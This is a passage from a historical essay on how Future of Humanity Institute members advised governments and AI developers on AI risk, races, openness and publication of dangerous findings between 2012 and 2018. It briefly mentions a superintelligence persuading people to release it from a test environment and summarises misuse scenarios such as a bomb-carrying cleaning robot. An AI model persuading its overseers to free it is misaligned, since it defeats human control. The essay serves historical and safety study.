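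So a race of some kind would very probably have happened without the book. OpenAI is the best argument that the book changed the race's course. The book sped up AI through OpenAI only if it persuaded Musk or Altman of something they would not otherwise have believed, they founded the laboratory as a result, and the laboratory moved the field faster than Google and others would have alone. Altman's praise supports the first condition, though it doesn't show what he believed before he read the book. Musk testified to a different reason for founding OpenAI. The third condition is plausible given what OpenAI became, but it can't be tested.

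*Superintelligence* therefore plausibly had some influence on who joined the race, and may have added a competitor, but it is much less plausible that the book caused the race. Any harm also has to be weighed against the safety research that the same publicity helped to fund, and the book may have made some competitors more careful.

### Bostrom's later view

*Bostrom Goes Unheard*, a commentary on a later interview with Bostrom, reports that he regretted focusing exclusively on the risks in the book. He thought it would be tragic if nobody ever built AI with general human abilities, and saw a small but growing chance that excessive fear would lead to that. The Daily Beast's *AI Doomers Are Starting to Admit It* reports that he worried about panic, though he still considered the level of concern slightly too low. By then, his once obscure worries had been taken up in an American executive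 order and at a British summit on AI safety.

In 2026 he went further in a working paper, "Optimal Timing for Superintelligence", which considers the interests of people alive today. Mindplex's *Bostrom on AI development* (2026) describes it as a mathematical case for "cautious acceleration" and a striking evolution from the precaution of 2014. The change is smaller than that suggests, because the book had always included the endnote about trading a year's delay against a percentage point of risk, and he had told the Royal Society in 2015 that it would be tragic never to develop machine intelligence fully. He came to regret that readers heard so much less about the benefits, which is a different complaint from saying that the book made anyone hurry.

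## What the institute told governments, 2012 to 2017

In the years around the publication of *Superintelligence*, members of FHI also advised governments directly, in written briefs, testimony and talks. Bostrom's typology implies that this could be riskier than publishing a book. An adviser who feared an AI race might therefore tell governments about accidents and the need for research, but leave out what the winner could gain. Much of the advice is public, so readers can check whether FHI's members did that.

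### A talk for the State Department

The earliest item is Bostrom's keynote at a conference that the US State Department hosted in about 2012, while he was still writing the book. The Oxford Martin School's ten-year review mentions the department but gives no title or summary of the talk, and Sandberg leaves the talk out of his list of the institute's appearances before parliaments and the United Nations. The talk therefore can't count as evidence of what Bostrom was willing to tell officials.

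Sandberg recalls that the Oxford Martin School, under Ian Goldin, wanted its researchers, including those at FHI, to answer the "so what?" question about how their work could change the world, and that it gladly supported their policy outreach abroad.

### Two papers for governments in 2014

In September 2014 FHI and several partners issued *Unprecedented Technological Risks*, a twelve-page policy brief. One partner was the Global Priorities Project, a collaboration between FHI and the Centre for Effective Altruism that studied how governments should set priorities. The brief has seven authors, including Bostrom, Nick Beckstead and the philosopher Toby Ord. It was public, and its proposals are for any "national government or intergovernmental agency".

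AI is one of four technologies in the brief, alongside synthetic biology, geoengineering (deliberate changes to the Earth's climate) and distributed manufacturing (making goods without central factories). The section on AI takes up less than a page, but the opening summary says that rapid progress in AI "could give a single country a decisive strategic advantage", the term Bostrom uses in his book. The reasoning in the AI section is that progress from roughly human ability to something far beyond it might be swift, because people could copy and edit a machine mind and it could communicate faster than humans do. A system strong enough in strategy, persuasion, hacking, research or economic production could then put its controllers decisively ahead of everyone else.

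The brief also warns of arms races as a danger of all four technologies as a group. The only one it individually links to an arms race is a hypothetical kind of manufacturing that builds objects atom by atom. It does not describe AI projects neglecting safety to win a race, although Bostrom had helped to model that a year earlier.

Bostrom and his co-authors report a 2012 survey in which leading AI researchers gave a 10% chance that machines would be able to do most human jobs within two decades, and a 50% chance by 2050. Their footnote, however, cites the institute's 2011 poll of 35 people at its own conference. The 2012 survey was real, so the citation was probably a mistake, but an official who looked it up would have found much weaker evidence than the text described.

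To show what such risks might cost, the brief starts with world output of $70 trillion a year. With no growth and a 3% discount rate, all future output is worth more than $2,000 trillion today. Bostrom and his co-authors assume a 10% chance of a technological catastrophe this century, or 0.1% a year, and assume that a catastrophe would destroy a tenth of the total value. The expected loss is then at least $200 billion a year. The 10% chance comes from participants at the 2008 Oxford conference on global risks, who were not a random sample.

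Another passage unintentionally illustrates the hazard of briefing governments. To show that a dangerous technology can arrive before politicians have time to react, Bostrom and his co-authors note that the atomic bombs fell on Japan only six years after Einstein's "warning letter" to President Roosevelt. But the letter, which raised the possibility of a German bomb, also prompted the American government to begin its own research. The brief does not discuss whether a sentence about decisive strategic advantage could affect a government in the same way.

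Its proposals are much more modest than that sentence. Governments could pay scientists to report on risks in their own fields, add unprecedented risks to national risk registers, and commission an independent review like the Stern Review on the economics of climate change. They could also set up a contact point where scientists could report safety concerns anonymously, and require laboratories in dangerous fields to insure against catastrophic accidents. The biology proposals are the most specific. For example, companies that make DNA to order would have to screen every order for dangerous sequences and keep records of their customers.

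The only proposal specific to AI is that governments should subsidise safe virtual environments, so that developers would test new systems inside them by default. Developers could then observe a system where its actions cannot affect the outside world. Bostrom had already argued in 2011 that a superintelligence might persuade people to release it from such confinement, so he is unlikely to have thought this would be enough.

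The Future of Humanity Institute brief explains that its advice is so general because many of the risks are "still too unknown", and some are too far off, for anyone to be confident in policies against a specific outcome. It therefore advises governments to prepare to act quickly later. This reasoning applies to the whole group of technologies, but it fits AI better than biology, where Bostrom and his co-authors made specific recommendations.

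The brief suggests that a country could propose that the United Nations issue guidance on transparency between governments about potentially dangerous new technology. This is in some tension with the institute's 2013 race model, in which knowledge of rivals' capabilities can increase the danger. The two positions are compatible, since the model also supports building trust and the guidance need not reveal who is ahead, but the brief does not mention the problem. If Bostrom was worried about information in AI races when he wrote for governments, it did not stop him from making a general call for openness.

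The British government published a milder version of the argument the same year. *Managing Existential Risk from Emerging Technologies* (Beckstead and Ord, 2014) appeared in the evidence volume of the Government Chief Scientific Adviser's annual report, which was intended for policymakers, legislators and people in business and research.

Beckstead and Ord repeat the brief's sentence about a decisive strategic advantage almost word for word in the introduction to their chapter, but never explain it. They also tone down the sentence that follows, replacing the brief's statement that experts widely recognise such scenarios as significant risks with one that experts recognise them as "potential low-probability high-impact events".

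About two of the chapter's six pages concern AI, and most of that space is about whether experts are worried. For their 2012 survey, Bostrom and the philosopher Vincent Müller contacted the 100 most-cited AI researchers, and 29 replied. The median estimate was an 8% chance that the long-run result of human-level AI would be extremely bad, meaning an existential catastrophe. Beckstead and Ord advise against taking the survey's figures at face value because AI researchers are not experts in forecasting social change, past predictions about AI have a mixed record, and those who replied may not represent the field.

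Beckstead and Ord cite, as the opposing view, a panel of about 20 leading researchers that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence convened in 2009. The panel doubted that machines would rapidly improve themselves or escape human control on a large scale, and wanted to reassure the public. They object that the panel gave no reasons for its scepticism and included nobody who held the concerns it dismissed.

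They conclude that nobody can rule out a genuine risk. They advise the government to support deeper investigation and to include long-term risks from AI in its horizon scanning, the routine search for problems that may arise in future. That seems a fair conclusion from such divided evidence. A civil servant would also have found it hard to conclude from those two pages that Britain must build superintelligence first.

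In a case study printed with the Beckstead and Ord chapter, Huw Price and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, both then at Cambridge, come slightly closer to the subject of competition. They observe that the world could decline to use geoengineering, but that short-term benefits and commercial interests will create strong incentives to go ahead with some other technologies. For those, they say, the task is to steer development towards safety. They do not discuss rivalry between states over AI.

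### A side event at the United Nations

Accounts differ about the event Bostrom attended at the United Nations in October 2015. Sandberg writes that Bostrom was invited to address the 70th General Assembly. *CBRN National Action Plans* (2015), published by the organiser, the United Nations Interregional Crime and Justice Research Institute (UNICRI), describes a smaller occasion, a side event held with Georgia's mission to the UN at the New York headquarters on 7 October. It was attended by 130 people from more than 65 countries. Side events take place alongside the UN's official meetings and are not sittings of the Assembly.

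The confusion is easy to understand. The Oxford Martin School's *Nick Bostrom sets out threats from future technologies at UN meeting* (2015) calls the occasion a side event held during the General Assembly meeting, and UNICRI's slides (2016) listed it under the heading "At the General Assembly". Gizmodo gave the date as 14 October, the day Bostrom's fellow speaker Max Tegmark posted the video online.

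AI was the event's second subject, after how countries should plan for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Georgia was there to present the first national plan written with UNICRI's support. According to *AI safety at the United Nations* (Tegmark, 2015), Tegmark's talk starts almost two hours into the recording, and Bostrom's starts about twenty minutes later. The UN also webcast the event, so the briefing was public.

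The Oxford Martin School quotes Bostrom as telling the delegates that "all the really big existential risks are in the anthropogenic category", meaning people cause them. He said humans had already survived earthquakes, plagues and asteroid strikes, but this century would bring entirely new factors.

Beckstead and Ord had given the arithmetic behind this argument in their chapter. Humans have existed for about 200,000 years, or 2,000 centuries. If natural disasters had a 1 in 500 chance of wiping them out in each century, the chance of surviving this long would be (1 − 1/500)²⁰⁰⁰, which is less than 2%. The natural risk is therefore probably lower than 1 in 500 per century. New technologies have no such record, so the same reasoning cannot show that their risk is low.

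UNICRI had the more immediate concern that terrorists might use autonomous systems to deliver chemical or biological materials. This is a different problem from a machine escaping its makers' control, and it shows how security officials could fit a talk on future AI into a subject they already worked on. In the published quotations, Bostrom does not mention decisive strategic advantage or a race.

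In a thread on the web forum LessWrong, *Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom speak about AI risk at UN*, a commenter was puzzled that Bostrom had gone to the UN at all. The commenter recalled that Bostrom had previously doubted whether policy could yet help with AI, except perhaps through more funding, though he thought it could help with other existential risks. This recollection is second-hand, but it agrees with the brief Bostrom had signed a year earlier, which contains many measures for biology and one for AI.

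### Evidence to the House of Commons

In 2016 the White House asked the public for information about AI. Sandberg does not mention a reply when he describes the institute's policy reports, but he gives only examples, so FHI may still have sent one.

The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2016) is a full record of the public session on 24 May at which FHI's Owen Cotton-Barratt answered questions for an inquiry into robotics and AI. He appeared beside Richard Moyes of Article 36, an organisation concerned with weapons. Cotton-Barratt had co-written the 2014 brief, so he knew the argument about strategic advantage well.

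He did not use it. Asked how close general-purpose AI was, he said that in several surveys the average expert gave human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving by some date between 2040 and 2050, and perhaps a 10% chance of arriving in the 2020s. Asked what legislators should do, he said it was too early for definitive answers to the long-term questions and they should not try to create any. But rules tend to last, so those written for current systems should still make sense if the systems become far more capable.

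Much of the session was about transparency. Graham Stringer, an MP on the committee, asked how anyone could be accountable for a system whose decisions nobody understood. Cotton-Barratt distinguished between a system that its programmers understand, one that its users understand, and one that any member of the public could examine. He wanted more research on the problem. He admitted that for most technologies it would be too early, because research is easier once there is something to study, but he argued that AI might change society so drastically that it was worth starting ahead of time.

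Cotton-Barratt also suggested that a ban on machines deciding to kill might be a natural line to hold, even if crossing it looked useful in the short term, and that a person should have a meaningful part in any sufficiently important decision. He came closest to discussing power when Chris Green, another MP, asked about governments that might use AI to monitor what people say. Cotton-Barratt was not too worried about Britain, but thought leaders in some other countries might do this if they had the technology.

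Earlier that day, Victoria Borwick had asked another panel whether Britain risked losing market share. Philip Nelson, the chair of Research Councils UK, agreed that it did. He pointed to South Korea, which had invested about $100 million a year for a decade, and to a Japanese programme of $350 million, and said he worried about "keeping pace". MPs and research funders were already thinking about AI as an economic contest, and FHI's witness neither encouraged the idea nor warned against it. He did tell the committee that Britain led the world in studying the long-term effects of AI, a kind of leadership that carried little danger.

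FHI also submitted written evidence jointly with the Global Priorities Project, the Cambridge centre and the Future of Life Institute. According to FHI's summary of his oral and written evidence, Cotton-Barratt urged governments to keep a broadly global view and not to act as though AI had a clear upper limit. He preferred broad principles to narrow recommendations because they would be easier to apply to new developments. A government that took the point about upper limits seriously could conclude that AI was dangerous or that it was a very good investment, though his advice to take a global view counts against the second conclusion.

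### The report for Finland's foreign ministry

The institute's most elaborate advice for diplomats, the Global Priorities Project's public report *Existential Risk: Diplomacy and Governance* (2017), hardly dealt with AI. Finland's foreign ministry paid for the report, which drew on workshops in Oxford and Helsinki. Cotton-Barratt was one of its six authors. The project had also produced a report on global catastrophic risks with the Global Challenges Foundation in 2016.

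The 2017 report describes superintelligence in about half a page. It cites a survey in which the median expert expected a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2040 and a 75% chance of superintelligence within 30 years after that. It warns that the sample was small and possibly biased. The report says superintelligence might be hard to control, or might make other risks worse by "destabilising political equilibria". That phrase could cover a country that gains a decisive lead, but a diplomat would have to infer this.

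The first recommendation is to create international rules for research into cooling the Earth by reflecting sunlight. The second is to prepare scenario plans and exercises for severe engineered pandemics, and the third is to draw more international attention to existential risk in general. None of the three is specific to AI.

Cotton-Barratt and his colleagues say they gathered 107 ideas and discarded any that were duplicates, too vague, too specific to a single actor, or not of concern to the international community, such as those relevant mainly to one group of researchers. They then scored the rest for difficulty, value and existing resources. Seventeen ideas survived the first round, six the second and three the third. None of the ideas that the appendix lists as reaching the later rounds is specifically about AI. A proposal for much more research funding, which would have helped work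 on AI safety, was among the last six, but they dropped it because of feedback at a workshop.

The rule about research communities may have removed some AI proposals, since much of the institute's advice on AI was for the people building it. The Global Priorities Project report also says that engineered pandemics, geoengineering and superintelligence are all hard to govern, because few existing instruments apply to unprecedented technologies and nobody knows what new ones should look like. The first two still received a recommendation each, perhaps because they gave diplomats something to start from. The World Health Organisation already ran exercises for disease outbreaks, and some climate researchers were already asking for rules.

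The report considers the effects of discussing risks more than any of the institute's earlier advice to governments did. Cotton-Barratt and his colleagues concede that even discussing how to govern geoengineering might weaken efforts to cut emissions, because people may come to expect technology to solve the problem. They write that efforts to raise awareness of existential risk are very difficult to "take back" and that the way people frame the subject can matter a great deal, so they advise anyone planning to invest heavily in publicity to consult widely first. This is close to the advice in the paper on the unilateralist's curse, though the danger they name is that publicity might alienate researchers and technology companies, and they do not mention that it might start a race.

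They considered an agreement between scientific publishers not to print research that others could misuse. But a publisher might see no point in refusing a paper that it expected a competitor to accept. They dropped the idea, partly because export controls might already serve the same purpose.

They were cautious about framing but still recommended publicity. They suggested a resolution in the UN General Assembly, training courses for officials and possibly a UN office for existential risk. They had recently taught a session at the Geneva Centre for Security Policy. They also thought it would be "very valuable" for an expert in the international community to found an advocacy group, and expected private donors to pay for it. So by 2017 people working with FHI were advising others to campaign about existential risk, a category broad enough to include AI.

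### Parliament in 2017

On 19 July 2017, Bostrom raised the subject of an arms race at a joint meeting of two British all-party parliamentary groups, one for future generations and one on AI. Such groups are informal gatherings of members from different parties and, unlike select committees, have no official powers. The astronomer Martin Rees chaired the meeting, and the group for future generations published a summary, *Long Term Artificial Intelligence Risks*.

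According to the summary, Bostrom gave policymakers three challenges. The first was to keep powerful systems under human control, a problem he thought received far too few resources. The second was to coordinate globally, because people have long used new technologies to fight wars and oppress one another. He said that an "AI arms-race mentality", in which companies and countries seek a geopolitical edge, should seriously scare us. The third was to ask whether digital minds might one day deserve moral protection.

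His listeners also heard from people who disagreed with him. Edward Felten, a former deputy chief technology officer at the White House, expected AI to remain a collection of narrow tools, and worried more about what people would do to each other with them. Joanna Bryson of the University of Bath thought that the need for time, space and energy would limit any AI. Shahar Avin of Cambridge suggested that governments would find it easier to regulate computer hardware than algorithms, because hardware is physical and some countries have much more of it than others.

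Bostrom also testified before the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence. The committee's *Call for evidence* (2017) explains that the House appointed it on 29 June 2017 to study the economic, ethical and social implications of AI. The contents list of the committee's *Collated Oral Evidence Volume* shows that Bostrom and the computer scientists Wendy Hall and Michael Wooldridge answered its first eight questions. According to *Artificial Intelligence?*, The Entrepreneurs Network's commentary on the committee's work, Bostrom "didn't go into the risks", while FHI's written evidence was explicit about long-term safety and offered help with policy. If that is right, the institute did tell the Lords about its concerns, and the difference between the oral and written evidence may only reflect what the committee asked.

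### What officials heard

The table compares the advice whose content is on record.

| Occasion | Audience | Share about AI | Advice specific to AI | Advantage or races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy brief, 2014 | Governments in general | One of four technologies | Safe virtual test environments | Explains decisive strategic advantage; mentions arms races in general |
| Chief Scientific Adviser's volume, 2014 | British policymakers and others | About two pages of six | Investigate further; include AI in horizon scanning | One sentence on decisive strategic advantage |
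| UN side event, 2015 | Delegates and others from over 65 countries | Second subject | None in the published quotations | Neither in the published quotations |
| Commons committee, 2016 | MPs | Almost all | More research; rules that allow for far better systems | Neither |
| Report for Finland, 2017 | Diplomats and international bodies | About half a page on the risk | None | A vague reference to political instability |
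| Parliamentary groups, July 2017 | British politicians | All | More resources for safety; global coordination | Warns against an arms race |

In 2014, officials could read in a volume the British government published that AI might give one country a decisive advantage. FHI's members included this idea even though an adviser worried about an AI race would have had most reason to leave it out. They put it far more gently than Bostrom did in his book, and nothing in these documents urges a government to build advanced AI before its rivals.

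The explicit language about strategic advantage seems to fade after 2014. A change of authors cannot fully explain this, because Cotton-Barratt helped to write the 2014 brief, testified in 2016 and helped to write the 2017 report. He may have grown more careful once the book had made the subject famous. But in 2016 he was also answering MPs who mostly asked about transparency and weapons, and in 2017 he was choosing proposals that diplomats could carry out. If the institute had a policy of avoiding the subject, Bostrom was not following it in July 2017, when he told politicians that the arms race was a danger.

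The better-documented explanation for the modest advice is that the institute did not know what to recommend. The 2014 brief states that many of the risks were too poorly understood for specific measures, and Cotton-Barratt told the Commons much the same about AI two years later. Neither statement suggests that governments would be safer if they knew less.

It is harder to tell whether anyone at FHI said more in private. One news heading on the institute's site, *US IARPA Director Jason Matheny visits*, refers to the head of the American intelligence services' research agency, but it does not include what he and his hosts discussed. Matheny had once worked at FHI, and the 2014 brief had recommended that governments join or copy one of IARPA's forecasting programmes. He and his former colleagues could have talked about particular countries or companies in a way that nobody would put in a public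 report. But FHI had already published the claim that AI might determine which country became dominant, so they did not need a private meeting to tell him that.

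## Advice to AI developers on what to publish

FHI's members also advised AI developers, who had far more to disclose than philosophers or ministers because they held the code, data and test results. The main public advice came in Bostrom's 2017 paper on openness in AI development and a 2018 report on how people might misuse AI.

### What a developer can share

Musk, Altman and others had recently founded OpenAI and made openness part of its brand. Musk had said that the best defence against misuse was "to empower as many people as possible to have AI". Bostrom knew of no academic work that directly examined whether this openness was a good idea. He thanks DeepMind's three founders, Hassabis, Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, for comments or discussion, so his ideas reached OpenAI's main rival as well as the readers of a policy journal.

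A laboratory can be open in different ways and to different degrees. Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu already presented much of their research at conferences, but a laboratory could go much further, for instance by installing webcams and microphones so outsiders could follow its meetings.

In the near term, Bostrom thinks almost any increase in openness does good, because more people can use existing techniques at little cost. He makes an exception for things like the code of autonomous weapons. Over a somewhat longer period, the effect is less clear. If a law or custom made all companies give away their discoveries, they might spend less on research. But a single laboratory that chose to be open would probably speed up progress a little.

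For the long term, he asks how openness affects both the problem of controlling very advanced AI and the "political problem" of getting whoever owns it to use it for the common good. He thinks the effects depend on what the developer shares.

| What the developer shares | Bostrom's long-term verdict |
|---|---|
| Science and source code | Risky close to the arrival of advanced AI, because it tightens the race; less costly long before |
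| Data | Much like science and code, with added privacy problems; many data sets suit only one application |
| Safety techniques and risk analysis | Good, unless it gives away too much else |
| Capabilities and expected progress | Mixed: society can prepare better, but the race may get worse |
| Goals, plans and governance | Generally good, because it builds trust |

Bostrom is less critical of openness about capabilities here than in *Superintelligence*, where he called the race models "unequivocal" about the danger of knowing rivals' positions. He now attributes that result to "one simple model" and weighs it against the benefits of foresight. He also points out that a government that can see what a laboratory's AI can do will know when to take it over. Publishing code, by contrast, gives a government less reason to take over a laboratory, because there is less to seize.

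Bostrom also considers developers who would tell only a narrow audience about their capabilities. Some people might prefer this because they fear a public controversy like the one over genetically modified crops in Europe. Others would object that the issues are too important to leave to programmers, executives and officials. Bostrom does not choose between these views, so the paper is poor evidence that FHI had a settled preference for private disclosure.

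### How openness shrinks a lead

Developers differ in their algorithms, computing power and data. If they all have the same algorithms, they differ only in computing power and data, and more of them end up close to the leader.

This matters because some safety work may be possible only after the rest of the system is finished. Bostrom supposes that this work takes six months. Say the leader finishes its AI on 1 January and needs until 1 July to design, install and test the controls. If the nearest rival is six months behind, the leader can do all the work without falling behind. If openness has cut the lead to one month, a rival that skips the controls can launch on 1 February, five months before the leader is ready. To keep up, the leader would have to leave out five-sixths of the safety work.

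Openness also adds rivals, so a leader that waits has less reason to hope that all of them will be careful too. If each rival has an independent 20% chance of going ahead without controls, the chance that at least one does so is 20% with one rival and 67% with five. The arithmetic is the same as in the unilateralist's curse, although here a developer who goes ahead may be selfish rather than mistaken.

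Controls may also make an AI less effective. Bostrom's example is a safe AI that runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. Suppose the leader runs the safe AI for six months before a rival launches the unsafe one. If the two are otherwise equal and neither improves, the rival's AI catches up in less than two days. If the lead is one month, it catches up in about seven hours. Even a long lead therefore provides only temporary safety, and Bostrom suggests that the leader use the time to find controls that reduce performance less, or to reach a global arrangement that prevents the launch of unsafe systems.

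The downsides of openness depend on when it happens. If advanced AI is decades away, whatever a laboratory publishes now will probably have spread by then anyway. A laboratory could therefore publish openly at first and stop later. But a developer that can stop at any time has not really committed itself to sharing, so its rivals have as much reason to race as before.

Outsiders may be especially useful for safety work. A developer can test how well its AI performs, but can more easily fool itself about how safe the AI is. Outsiders may also care more about the public good than employees do. A very altruistic laboratory might be better off without outsiders, but Bostrom notes that most groups will think they are exceptionally altruistic whether or not they are. He favours partial openness, in which outsiders can contribute to a project's safety work and supervise its plans and goals.

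Bostrom agrees with Musk that openness makes it less likely that a small group will monopolise AI, but he is much less confident that many AIs would keep one another in check. Laboratories that share code may all build AIs with the same flaw, and competition among modern humans did little to protect the other human species that once lived alongside them.

Openness could even help a small group to win. In a footnote, Bostrom sketches a model in which building an AI takes several key ideas. Suppose it takes three, and a lone researcher has a 10% chance of finding each one in a given period. A team of ten then has a 65% chance of finding each. If everybody works in secret, the team has a 28% chance of finding all three and the lone researcher has a 0.1% chance. If two of the ideas are already public, their chances of success rise to 65% and 10%. Whether this is desirable depends on whether one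 trusts large organisations or small ones more.

Overall, he thinks a closer race would probably increase existential risk, while letting outsiders take part would probably reduce it. He calls his conclusions tentative, and the paper does not estimate how large either effect is.

### If only people now alive count

Someone who cares mainly about people now alive may reach a different conclusion, because openness might bring superintelligence sooner. As *Superintelligence* argues, more of those people may live to benefit if it arrives earlier.

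A close race might also spread the benefits more widely. Suppose ten groups would each get a tenth of the benefits if they shared their research, but would otherwise each have a one-in-ten chance of getting everything. The expected share is the same either way, but most people would prefer the guaranteed tenth, as in the galaxies example in *Superintelligence*.

Safety still matters from this point of view, since a catastrophe would also kill people now alive. Bostrom says only that it is "more plausible" on this view that a closer race would be good. He also expects small increases in openness to have at most a modest effect on the speed of AI development, which limits how many lives they could save.

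### A public list of misuses

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) began with a workshop, "Bad Actor Risks in Artificial Intelligence", which Miles Brundage of FHI and Shahar Avin of Cambridge chaired in Oxford in February 2017. The report lists participants from OpenAI, DeepMind, Google and Microsoft Research, as well as specialists in security and law. On the first day they discussed threats and then defences. On the second, a smaller group voted on which measures seemed useful and feasible. According to *How to Prepare for the Malicious Use of AI* (Cussins, 2018), the report was 100 pages long and had 26 authors from 14 institutions.

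The report covers deliberate attacks with technology that existed or was plausible within five years. It leaves out races in which developers neglect safety, although Brundage and colleagues call such threats "real, important, and urgent". They asked policymakers to work closely with technical researchers, and asked researchers to consider misuse when choosing projects and to warn the people who might be affected. They also wanted the field to borrow good practices from areas such as computer security and to bring more kinds of people into the discussion.

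Brundage and colleagues offered publication options to investigate rather than rules, so researchers were not required to stop publishing. Researchers could assess the risks of a finding before deciding how much to release, from a vague description of the result, to an outline of the algorithm, to working code and a trained model with tutorials. A program that imitates a particular person's voice, for example, might be too risky to publish in full.

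Developers could also let customers use an AI through a central service without giving them the code. The provider could then limit how fast anyone used it and forbid abuse. But customers might be able to reconstruct the model from its answers. Central control would also concentrate power, which some people at the workshop considered the biggest threat from AI. Another option was to share dangerous findings only with organisations that met certain standards of security and ethics.

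Brundage and colleagues worried that companies would use the risk of misuse as an excuse for commercial secrecy, so they wanted anyone who adopted new limits on openness to explain them publicly. They doubted that restricting code would stop well-funded attackers, who could steal it, but thought restrictions could be part of a wider effort to hinder weaker attackers.

The report itself was a public list of ways to do harm. In one story, an AI studies the online profile of a woman who manages a security robot, and the attackers send her an infected brochure about model trains. In another, a cleaning robot carrying a bomb joins the other robots in a ministry and explodes when it recognises the finance minister. The stories contain no instructions for building anything, so they are idea hazards and attention hazards rather than data hazards. Still, they show an attacker which plans experts consider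 plausible. Bostrom had warned in 2011 that this can narrow an enemy's search.

The organisers held the workshop under the Chatham House rule, which lets participants use what they hear but not reveal who said it. The rule therefore did not stop ideas from spreading. Brundage and colleagues then sent a draft to everyone who had attended and to other experts. Circulating drafts is common practice, but it gave dozens of people a chance to object before publication, much as the paper on the unilateralist's curse recommends. Brundage and colleagues do not mention a separate check for dangerous content in their account of the writing process. They did recognise the general problem, and asked how organisations could share lessons from simulated attacks without teaching real attackers.

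They justified publishing by arguing that attacks would increase unless people prepared defences, and that the first step was to make people aware of the problem. They also sought attention for the report, evidently judging that this attention hazard was worth creating. The Future of Humanity Institute announced the report on its website, and Avin presented the workshop's findings in a talk just before the report came out. Y Combinator (2018) interviewed Brundage for its podcast, and Avin discussed the report on the Future of Life Institute's *Navigating AI Safety*.

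### When publication helps defenders

A year later OpenAI tried one of the ideas in the report. In February 2019 it announced GPT-2, a program that could write plausible text, but held back the larger versions because people might use them to mass-produce fake news and reviews. It released them in stages and called this "an experiment in responsible disclosure". Brundage, Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, who had all worked on the 2018 report, helped write the announcement. Clark and Amodei were already at OpenAI when they worked on the report, so the idea may not have come from FHI.

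Other researchers objected to holding back GPT-2. Richard Socher, chief scientist of the software company Salesforce, published a similar model in full and argued that defenders needed access to it. A team at the University of Washington built Grover, a program that wrote fake news, so that people could study the threat and learn to detect such text. Two master's students at Brown University reproduced GPT-2 to show that withholding it was futile.

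In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe of FHI's governance centre noticed that both sides were borrowing from computer security, where researchers commonly report a flaw to the software's maker before publishing it. They asked whether the comparison with AI was sound.

In Shevlane and Dafoe's framework, publication helps attackers who can use the knowledge but could not have obtained it otherwise. The effect is greatest for people in what they call a "Goldilocks zone" of ability, who are skilled enough to apply a finding but not to discover it themselves. What a researcher releases determines who falls into that zone. A new scientific idea mostly helps strong teams, while a finished model also helps people who could not afford to train one. Publication helps defenders if they did not already know about the problem, a remedy exists, and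 they can spread it easily.

Software flaws usually meet these conditions, because programmers can often write a fix within weeks and distribute it online. Flaws in locks are less likely to meet them. In 2003, for example, a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the whole system. Nuclear technology is a worse case, because publishing methods for enriching uranium in the 1960s would have helped countries build bombs but would not have helped anyone design better bunkers.

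Shevlane and Dafoe think that misuse of AI is often harder to defend against than a software flaw. Criminals had recently used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone, and no programmer can patch people's habit of recognising one another by voice. Programs that detect AI-made content are only a partial defence. When Grover's makers used a detector to filter out its most obvious fakes, the rest were harder to catch. Large defenders such as Facebook could also make many of the discoveries themselves, so they would learn less from publication.

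Researchers often say that publishing does little harm because somebody else will soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe reject this excuse and tell researchers to ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. This is a useful addition to the unilateralist's curse, a model in which one optimist acts despite the others' doubts. It addresses a different problem, that everybody might publish something harmful because each expects the others to.

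They tentatively conclude that publishing AI research would harm security, on balance, in "a significant fraction of cases". Their argument is convincing for impersonation, but weaker for AI that finds flaws in software, because programmers can still patch those flaws if they keep up. They do not measure any of the factors in their framework. They also leave out the wider benefits of open science, so a finding that makes attacks easier might still be worth publishing.

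### Help for other organisations

FHI also gave advice that it did not publish. Sandberg writes that its researchers helped other organisations think about their policies on information hazards and about particular hazards. He does not name the organisations or say when this happened. He says this just after mentioning the institute's work on information hazards in biotechnology, so some of the advice may have been about pathogens rather than AI. His account at least shows that FHI's researchers used the theory in practical decisions, and that other organisations found this useful enough to involve them.

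In 2025 and 2026, leading American laboratories have usually published system cards or model cards with their main models. These describe what the models can do and often include tests of whether they could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon. The laboratories mostly sell access to their best models through their own services and keep the code and much of the training method private. Other developers, including several in China, let anyone download their models. The American practice resembles the partial openness that Bostrom recommended, but it also protects trade secrets. Companies were already moving toward central access for commercial reasons when Brundage and colleagues suggested it as a safeguard.

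## Why the institute wrote papers and did not campaign

By 2018 FHI's members had published a great deal of advice about AI, but the institute is not known to have organised a petition about it, lobbied for a particular law or appealed to voters. Yet Sandberg writes that its members "acted as public intellectuals and spread ideas through all available media". In November 2006 the institute helped start Overcoming Bias, a group blog from which LessWrong later grew. Members wrote for *New Scientist* and BBC Future, and in 2014 Armstrong published *Smarter Than Us*, a popular book about machine intelligence. Since members spoke so readily to the public, it is puzzling that they apparently never asked it to demand anything.

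Five explanations are plausible, and they predict different things.

| Explanation | What we should find if it is right |
|---|---|
| Fear of information hazards | Silence about the most dangerous subjects, such as races, and members who mention holding work back |
| Money and university appointments | Academic papers while money is short, and more freedom once it is not |
| Too early to know what to recommend | Vague advice that becomes more specific as research advances |
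| Dislike of media attention | Few interviews and little popular writing |
| Leaving advocacy to other groups | A habit of handing work over, and support for people who campaign |

More than one of these can be true, and some may explain the early years better than the later ones.

### Papers that a university could recognise

Sandberg recalls that in the early years the institute's members "felt strongly constrained to produce papers that were academically legible". Some researchers it hired also had to produce work that made sense to the outside faculty members on the appointment panels.

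Contracts lasted two or three years, and the institute offered an extension to perhaps 30% of the people it hired. Most researchers could therefore expect to need another job soon, probably at another university. A philosopher who had spent two years organising a petition would have had little to show the next hiring panel. This is enough to explain why members wrote papers instead of campaigning, whatever they thought about information hazards.

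The institute's income was also small. By Sandberg's count, 60% of it between 2005 and 2016 came from the Oxford Martin School, 20% from the insurer Amlin and 20% from private donors. These percentages seem to leave out research grants, such as the European Union's money for the project on human enhancement. The School gave £1.3 million for 2006 to 2012, or roughly £200,000 a year, and another £1.2 million for 2012 to 2014.

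The institute's funders do not seem to have wanted it to stay quiet. The School, its largest source of money, pressed its researchers to be relevant to policy, and James Martin himself spoke up for FHI when he visited Oxford. A funder that wants policy relevance may still object to a political campaign, but Sandberg does not mention this happening.

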